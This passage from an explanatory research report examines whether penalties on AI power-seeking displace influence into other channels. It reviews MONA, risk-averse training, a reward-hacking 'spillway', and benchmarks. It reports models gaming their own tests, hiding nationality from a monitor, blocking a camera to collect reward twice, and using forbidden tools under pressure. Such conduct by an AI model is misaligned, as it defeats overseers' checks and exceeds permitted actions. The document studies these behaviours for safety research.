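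The recommender in the simulation could also influence readers by giving them good recommendations, which brought them back more often. The researchers deliberately left it free to do this because they thought a good service may earn loyalty. This loyalty resembles the reliance in Oberman's model of an adviser, so a designer worried about reliance would have to mark loyalty as delicate too.

Doing so would work well in Oberman's example, where the designer would calculate approval as if reliance had stayed where plain answers would have left it. A flattering message would then lower the adviser's approval by 0.1 with no later gain, so the adviser would never send one, however much it valued later approval. But if users liked flattery at least as much as a good answer, the adviser would have no reason to avoid it, and reliance would grow as a side effect.

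Cutting off one path to influence can also shift an agent to another. In the two-channel example, a penalty of 7.5 on acquisition led the agent to acquire nothing and use 2.5 units of persuasion. If the designer also removes the credit for persuasion, persuasion no longer meets any of the shared need, so it drops to 0 and acquisition rises to 1.25. Total influence is halved, but the agent is again using the channel that the penalty was supposed to close.

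In practice, the default is hard to estimate. A designer has to work out how a user's beliefs would have developed if the agent had behaved differently, and even the user's actual beliefs are hard to observe. Experiments alone can't provide this estimate for effects that unfold over several steps, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions. In a simulation, the extra work added less than 15 percent to training time.

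### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for rewards that arrive later, which is how an agent can learn to cultivate a user for months. The method in Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), *MONA*, removes that credit. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An agent trained this way receives, for each step,

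reward = immediate reward for the step + overseer's approval of the step

and nothing for what happens afterwards. The approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be, so the agent can still learn long plans, provided that the overseer sees the point of each step. A MONA agent on Armstrong's grid would build a second agent only if the overseer approved of building it.

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended partly on passing its own tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same right answer. With MONA, writing easy tests couldn't earn the model more reward later, and it wrote better ones. The MONA-trained model got a lower measured reward, but its programs did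 much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

In another setting, a model processed loan applications while a monitor checked its notes for references to the applicant's nationality, which helped predict whether the loan would go well. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in a form the monitor missed, which is concealment rather than displacement. MONA prevented this without a better monitor, because the reward for a note did not depend on the decision that followed. In the third setting, a gridworld, ordinary agents learned to block a camera and then collect the same reward twice, but MONA agents did not.

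The overseer must not base approval on actual outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step cheating became possible again. If a company approved its assistant's messages based on which users were still subscribed six months later, the assistant would again have an incentive to make users rely on it.

The researchers prove that under MONA the agent still gains by controlling its current approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will have good results. They suggest that agents could explain their actions before the overseer approves them, but acknowledge that this could make the problem worse. An overseer who hears such an explanation is in a similar position to the analysts in the farm trial, who usually ended up siding with the agent. If the overseer is the user, a single flattering message can earn immediate approval, and MONA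 does nothing to prevent this.

MONA can also make agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that baffled top players until they understood it was brilliant. An overseer wouldn't have approved the move, so an agent trained with MONA would have had no reason to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think the harm those systems could do by inventing strange strategies is still limited. They wrote that in January 2025. The case for accepting less capable agents has since become stronger, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026.

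### Making large gains worth little

A penalty makes gains costly. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, proposes training agents so that each further gain is worth less to them than the last. The aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount and thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe as payment. The proposed alternative is an AI whose preferences roughly follow

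u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects. At $100 this is worth 0.63 and at $394 it is worth 0.98, and no amount of money is ever worth more than 1.

Suppose this AI believes that a rebellion has a 50 percent chance of success and that people are only 51 percent likely to pay what they promise. Rebellion is then worth at most 0.50 to it. A promised $394 is worth 0.51 × about 0.98, which is very slightly more than 0.50, so the AI cooperates. For an AI that discounts the future by 10 percent a year, gradual payments of about 10 cents a day would be worth the same. If the AI thought rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay, no promised payment would be enough.

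It matters a lot here whether influence over people's beliefs counts as a resource. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes resources as things like money and compute, and defines wealth as net worth plus future payments. By this definition, an agent does not become wealthier by persuading an official to trust it. But if the agent could turn that influence into money, the influence should lose value along with the money. An agent that values $394 nearly as much as a fortune has little reason to talk an official into handing over a fortune.

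Making an agent risk-averse about money does not cover influence that serves its goal without involving money. For example, an agent might care about the outcome of an election and be able to change it only by persuading voters. It could be very cautious in gambles over dollars and still take any risk to win votes, and a small salary would not deter it. *Risk-Averse AIs* rejects the cheaper option of paying AIs in points on similar grounds, because an AI that was risk-averse about points might also care about paperclips and rebel to get them. The hope is that caution about real resources will carry over to whatever the AI ultimately values, because those resources can be turned into almost anything. That argument applies to influence over voters only if the agent can buy it.

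Risk aversion also does little to prevent small, safe gains. An AI that is too risk-averse would rather steal $10 with 99 percent certainty than wait for $394 that it might not receive, which is why the proposal avoids extreme risk aversion. Persuading a user who already trusts the agent is similarly a small gain at low risk. So this kind of training seems better suited to preventing a sudden grab for power than to keeping users from gradually relying more on the agent.

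*Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which risk aversion that language models learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to enormous stakes. The experiments involved only resources, so they don't show whether this caution would extend to persuasion. A fairly inexpensive test would be to train a model on gambles over money and then offer it gambles over votes or readers' opinions.

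### Choosing an outlet in advance

The remaining proposal assumes that some training rewards will be flawed and that a model will learn something bad from them. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests choosing in advance what the model will learn. The chosen motivation is a simple desire to score well on the current task, by whatever criteria the developer describes. It is meant to work like a dam's spillway, which releases excess water through a safe channel before it damages the wall.

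Suppose a coding task rewards a model for passing tests, and the model finds it can make the program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. Training reinforces whatever motive led to the trick. That might be a motive to deceive people or gain power, which could affect the model's behavior in other tasks. If developers have already given the model a motive to score well, and taught it to treat that motive as normal during training, training should mostly strengthen that motive instead.

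Once the model is in use, developers tell it truthfully that it will get the highest score unless it behaves dangerously. Because it can't raise its score by cheating, the model should then act on its other motives, which the developers hope are good.

The proposal deliberately shifts the motive for cheating, much as displacement shifts influence from one channel to another. It doesn't measure influence directly, but it would help when a model seeks influence for the sake of a score. If Williams and colleagues' booking model talked users out of trips to get a better rating, a guaranteed rating would remove that reason, but it would change nothing if the model had picked up a habit of discouraging people whenever a tool failed. Redwood Research raises the same problem for cheating in general, though it expects such habits to be easier to spot and train away.

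The model also has to believe what developers tell it about scores, so anyone who could pass for a developer could describe a new way to score well and have the model pursue it. Redwood Research wants the model to care only about scores that its developers have sanctioned, but this still requires checking who is speaking.

Teaching a model that seeking scores is acceptable might also make it cheat earlier and more often. The desire to score well might crowd out better motives, leaving the model with no good ones to act on once the developers satisfy that desire. The model might connect its skills with wanting a score and try less hard when the score is guaranteed. Redwood Research was still running its first experiments when it published the idea, so nobody outside had evidence of how serious these problems would be.

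### What the designer has to measure, and what it costs

The last column of the table applies each proposal to the adviser in Oberman's example.

| Proposal | What the designer has to know | Likely loss of usefulness | Effect on the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward human power | How likely each affected person is to achieve each possible goal | Less help for the user when other people count too | May build reliance if the user achieves more that way |
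| Path-specific objective | How reliance would have developed by default | Any reward that depends on the protected path | Stops building reliance, unless flattery is also popular at once |
| MONA | How useful an overseer expects each step to be | Good plans that the overseer can't recognise | Stops building reliance, with the same exception |
| Risk aversion | Which gambles over resources the agent accepts | Refusing instructions that slightly raise the risk of a catastrophe | None, since approval isn't wealth |
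| Chosen outlet | Whether the agent flatters for the sake of a score | Possibly effort, once the score is guaranteed | Stops if it wants the score, continues if flattery is a habit |

Risk aversion is the easiest of these alternatives to check, because the developer knows the odds and the prizes and can use a formula to find the right choice. But the check covers only gambles over resources, and an agent can gain influence through reliance and persuasion without gambling or gaining resources. Measuring human power covers far more, because human power falls whenever someone becomes less able to achieve their possible goals, whatever the cause. However, the measure misses lost skills that the robot's help makes up for. It also requires a model of how everyone concerned behaves, and the calculations so far involve a few people on small grids.

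MONA reduces performance most where an agent is better than its overseer, as in Go or perhaps in mathematical research. A purchasing agent rarely needs a plan that its manager couldn't follow, so its loss would probably be small. Path-specific objectives reduce performance most where influencing people is part of the job. A tutor is supposed to change what a pupil believes, and would have little reason to teach if it got no credit for doing so. This matters less for the purchasing agent. Its designer would still have to choose the overseer carefully, though. If the manager who approves each step is also the person the agent lobbies for a bigger budget, MONA would reward any lobbying that succeeded immediately.

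## How to test whether a penalty has displaced influence-seeking

A developer who adds a power penalty, or tries one of the alternatives, needs to know whether the agent now has less influence or just gets it in a different way. This requires measuring several channels of influence in the same agent, trained with and without the penalty. The benchmarks published so far each cover a few channels, and they test finished models without varying the training.

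### What existing benchmarks measure

SysAdmin, the Linux benchmark, covers the gains a power penalty is most likely to count. Azarm and Wei gave seven models 2,800 tasks in total and had another model check the logs for five behaviours: self-preservation, increasing its own autonomy, acquiring resources, changing the environment without authorization, and concealment. The judge flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers agreed with it on 40 of them, 1.4 percent of all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest corrected rate, 5.56 percent, partly because it read the names of later tasks in its queue and started on them without instructions. Azarm and Wei regard that as closer to hallucination than to strategy.

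The judge flagged every run in which the researchers ordered a model to seek power, so it can detect obvious cases. But they tuned it to ignore unnecessary administrator rights where using them is standard practice, so the rates leave out some small gains in power. Each model also works alone on a server, with no user whose decisions it could change.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave models tasks that either a safe tool or a forbidden one could complete. The safe tool always returned an error. The researchers then sent up to 12 messages that increased the pressure, for example by shortening the deadline or cutting the model's resources. The forbidden tools came from cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes a model acquiring resources and copying itself. By the highest pressure level, models had used the forbidden tool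 in 46.9 percent of scenarios on average.

PropensityBench uses power mainly as a form of pressure, in messages that offer the model more authority or access if it finishes the task. Its list of dangerous capabilities includes "Dominating Other Agents" and "Undesirable Coordination", but the score records only whether the model called the forbidden tool, so it doesn't measure how much one agent's messages change what another agent does.

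*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the closest benchmark to a measure of influence over users. It tests 25 models on 3,000 messages from simulated users, and another model scores the replies on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. In the values test, a user puts an odd preference, such as a liking for palindromes, ahead of money, and the model either accepts the preference or steers the user back towards the money. Anthropic's models supported users' agency most overall but did worst of any developer's on this test.

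Every HumanAgencyBench test consists of one message and one reply, so it can't show whether a user changes their mind or comes to depend on the model. Sturgeon and colleagues leave longer conversations to future work. MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer benchmark that uses longer conversations, prompted by concern about harms such as loss of skill and over-reliance.

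| Channel | SysAdmin | PropensityBench | HumanAgencyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources and permissions | yes | yes, as one forbidden tool call | no |
| Gains that arrive later | access that the agent sets up for later use | no | no |
| Changing a person's decision | no | no | only what the model writes |
| Reliance that builds up | no | no | only what one reply encourages |
| Persuading other agents | no | no | no |

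None of the three benchmarks measures what a person does after talking to the model, how reliance grows over several sessions, or whether one agent can persuade another to do something. They also use unrelated tasks, so a model could score well on SysAdmin and badly on HumanAgencyBench without the two results being connected.

### Whether there is much to displace

If models rarely seek power, a penalty may have almost nothing to displace, and SysAdmin isn't the only benchmark with low rates of power-seeking. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office tasks that each had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's credits. The rules forbade the shortcut in most versions. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1 percent), and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those cases.

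Theory may also give less reason to expect power-seeking than it seems to. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the theorem of Turner and colleagues concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which differ from gaining power. The theorem also assumes almost nothing about designers, whereas in practice what matters is how agents behave after designers have chosen their rewards with some judgment.

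In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) accepts that there is some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the idea may predict little, because we often can't tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants.

Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity. Displacement requires much less. A purchasing agent that lobbies its manager may only be trying to get one purchase approved, and the reward for finishing the task is enough to explain that. Rewarding user approval can have the same effect. The booking model of Williams and colleagues learned to talk users out of trips because their ratings rewarded it, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it had a drive for power.

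*Instrumental Choices* has similar evidence for resources. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues audited all 86 shortcuts and judged 83 of them to be attempts to finish the task. In 74 of those 83, the model had tried the official procedure first. They found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. Telling the model that the stakes were critical made no difference to the number of shortcuts, but blocking the official procedure raised it from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. A penalty on one way of finishing a task might likewise push an agent towards another.

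The low rates also leave out ordinary requests, which a penalty on every new permission would cover. Azarm and Wei count only gains beyond what the task needs. If the purchasing agent that asked for a higher spending limit 20 times a month was justified each time, it would score close to zero on SysAdmin, but the penalty would still give it a reason to lobby instead. The low rates are a stronger objection to the version that Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest, which penalizes only the excess.

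Released models may also rarely take resources because their developers have already trained them not to. In that case, any displacement has already happened, and a benchmark that tests only for resource-taking would miss it.

### Evidence from text games

No published experiment seems to have trained language-model agents against acquiring resources and measured their influence through other channels before and after, though one may exist. The closest is a study of much simpler agents playing text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark. The benchmark labels how much power each action gains and whether it involves deception, killing, spying or other wrongs. Power includes money, physical energy and social influence.

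Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, trained reinforcement-learning agents to score points in ten of the games. They then steered the agents away from one kind of behaviour at a time and measured the others. At each choice, the probability of taking action a was a mixture:

π(a) = (1 − α) × P_agent(a) + α × P_classifier(a)

P_agent comes from the trained agent, and P_classifier comes from a model that favours actions without the unwanted behaviour. When α is 0, the agent follows its learned policy, and when α is 1, only the classifier determines its actions.

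An agent that chooses at random scores 100 on every kind of misconduct. The trained agents scored 164 for power and 162 for ethical violations overall. Steering against a single behaviour with α at 0.5 lowered these scores to about 96 and 100 on average. The drop could reflect restraint spreading to behaviours the researchers did not steer against, but more random choices would also move every score from about 160 towards 100. The agents' share of the available points also fell from 29.7 percent to 15.6 percent, towards the 12.0 percent that random play earns.

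The relations between behaviours are more relevant to displacement. Across the steered agents, killing, physical harm and power tended to rise or fall together, while deception and spying moved in the opposite direction. Mujtaba and colleagues think this reflects the games, where the alternative to killing someone is often a milder wrong such as lying to them. Displacement would produce it too, but the researchers steered the agents during play, after training, so the agents did not learn this pattern from losing reward.

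The same study did train some agents with a penalty, using a method from an earlier project. Training lowered the value of any action that a classifier flagged as immoral, harmful to others or power-seeking. These agents scored 106 for power. Their deception fell from 142 to 98 and their manipulation from 167 to 105, but they still earned 27.7 percent of the points. A training penalty can therefore reduce several of these behaviours at once without much loss of performance. Because the penalty covered all of them, the result can't show what happens to a behaviour that a penalty leaves out. Training the same agents again with only the power part of the penalty would be a fairly easy first test of displacement.

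### Training copies that differ only in the penalty

For language models, the simplest test is to train several copies of one model on the same tasks for the same number of steps, changing only the penalty's coefficient λ and setting it to 0 for one copy. Comparing a company's new model with its old one can't isolate the penalty's effect, because too much else changes. On HumanAgencyBench's test of social boundaries, for example, Claude 3.5 models scored about 90 percent, while Claude 4 models scored between 12 and 24 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues can't tell which change in training caused the drop, because they don't have access to the training details.

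The test should include several values of the penalty coefficient λ. In the two-channel example, persuasion rises steadily with λ until acquisition reaches zero, then stays level. A rise that appears at one value and disappears at the next is more likely to be noise.

The tasks must leave the agent more than one way to succeed. Suppose a purchasing agent needs an item that costs more than its spending limit. It could request a higher limit, talk its manager into buying the item, get another agent to buy it, or report that it can't make the purchase. If it could always buy the item within its limit, it would have little reason to use any other channel, with or without the penalty.

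Giving agents a way to report a problem can change the results a lot. In a small follow-up to *Instrumental Choices*, two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. When they also had an approved way to report the blockage, they took the shortcut in 4 of 18 runs. Researchers should run the test both with and without a reporting option, because displacement might appear only without one.

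Before training begins, researchers should write down which channels they will measure and how. Otherwise they could look through many channels and report whichever one rose. If a penalty affects none of ten channels and the researchers test each at the usual 5 percent level, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will appear to have changed.

| Channel | What to count |
|---|---|
| Acquisition | Money, permissions and compute in the system's own logs |
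| Steering users | How much more often users choose an option when it suits the agent |
| Reliance | How often users follow the agent's recommendations in later sessions |
| Late gains | What the agent holds at a fixed time after the episode ends |
| Other agents | Permissions of agents it starts, and approvals from other agents beyond what a plain request gets |

Steering is the hardest of these to separate from good advice. Researchers could flip a coin, as in the farm trial, to decide which of two equally good options helps the agent finish its task, then count how often users choose that option. If the agent has no hidden instruction to favour one side, any steering would come from its training. Simulated users would make it practical to run thousands of episodes, but researchers would still need a smaller trial with real people to confirm the result.

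The logs should record what each tool does, regardless of its name. In PropensityBench, OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 15.8 percent of scenarios when the tool's name suggested harm and in 59.3 percent when the same tool had a harmless name. A penalized agent might similarly give up only the tools with alarming names, which would be concealment rather than displacement.

Whoever judges the transcripts shouldn't know which copy produced them, and shouldn't be the judge that sets the penalty. Wei and colleagues used the same judge for both in the Old Bailey experiment.

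### The displacement quotient

Criminologists have a similar problem when police protect one neighbourhood and burglars may move to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003) proposed a weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in a surrounding "buffer" zone with the change in the protected area:

quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the protected area, the buffer zone and a control area. The subscripts 0 and 1 mean before and after the scheme. Dividing by C removes trends that affect the whole city. When the scheme reduces crime in the protected area, the denominator is negative, so a negative quotient means that crime in the buffer zone rose and a positive one means that it fell.

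With identical agents, the copy without a penalty plays the part of the control area, and the formula becomes simpler:

quotient = change in the unpenalized channel / change in the penalized channel

Each change is the penalized copy's rate minus the unpenalized copy's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty cuts acquisition from 40 percent of episodes to 5 percent, while steering of users rises from 10 percent to 19 percent. Dividing the change in steering by the change in acquisition gives 9/(−35), or −0.26, so about 26 percent of the reduction in acquisition has reappeared as steering. If steering had instead fallen from 10 percent to 3 percent, the quotient would be +0.20, indicating that the restraint had spread to steering.

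Other invented results for smaller coefficients could look like this:

| λ | Acquisition | Steering | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 10% | – |
| 0.5 | 22% | 14% | −0.22 |
| 1 | 10% | 17% | −0.23 |
| 2 | 5% | 19% | −0.26 |

A steady pattern like this would be much stronger evidence than the last row alone. The researchers should calculate a quotient for each unpenalized channel and one for all of them combined, because steering might rise while the use of other agents falls.

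The quotient gives an episode of steering the same weight as an episode of acquisition, but a principal may consider one worse than the other. In this example, the penalty does more good than harm only if an episode of steering is less than about 3.9 (35/9) times as bad as an episode of acquisition. The quotient also becomes unreliable when acquisition hardly changes. If acquisition falls from 2 percent to 1 percent while steering rises from 10 percent to 11 percent, the quotient is −1, which suggests complete displacement even though each rate changed by only one episode in a hundred.

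Crime research gives a reason not to assume displacement. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention schemes and found displacement in about a quarter of their observations. They found the opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits, about as often. Where crime did move to nearby areas, it tended to offset only part of the gain. The comparison with AI agents is loose, though, because a burglar who finds a street protected may give up for the night, whereas reinforcement learning repeats the same task thousands of times and strengthens whatever behavior still earns reward.

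### How many episodes the test needs

With 100 episodes for each copy, a rise in steering from 10 percent to 19 percent has a standard error of about 4.9 percentage points, which is how much the rise would typically vary by chance if the researchers repeated the test. The rise is 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of about two, so the result is compatible with a displaced share anywhere from zero to about half. With 400 episodes for each copy, the standard error falls to 2.5 points, the rise is 3.6 standard errors, and the displaced share lies between roughly 12 and 40 percent.

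Adding episodes isn't enough, because two copies trained in the same way can behave differently by chance. Suppose the underlying rate of steering typically varies by 4 points from one training run to the next. With one run per coefficient, the 9-point rise is only about 1.5 standard errors, even with 400 episodes per run. Training five copies per coefficient and splitting the 400 episodes among them raises this to about 2.5, but takes five times as much training.

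The test needs far more episodes when the unpenalized copy rarely acquires resources. In SysAdmin, models sought power in about 1.4 percent of tasks. If a penalty removed all of that and 26 percent of it reappeared as steering, steering would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that rise from a base of 10 percent, at two standard errors, would take more than 50,000 episodes for each copy. The test should therefore use tasks in which the unpenalized copy often acquires resources, including for legitimate reasons.

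### Channels that nobody listed

Even a well-run test can miss a channel that the researchers didn't think of. They can partly guard against this by also recording how often the agent gets the outcome it wants, by any means. Suppose the purchase goes through in 60 percent of episodes without the penalty and 58 percent with it. Acquisition has fallen by 35 points and steering has risen by only 9, so the purchase should have gone through much less often unless the agent had found another way. The researchers would then need to read the transcripts to find out what happened. The explanation might be harmless, such as the agent making a clearer, honest case to the manager, or it might be a channel to add to the list before the next round of training.
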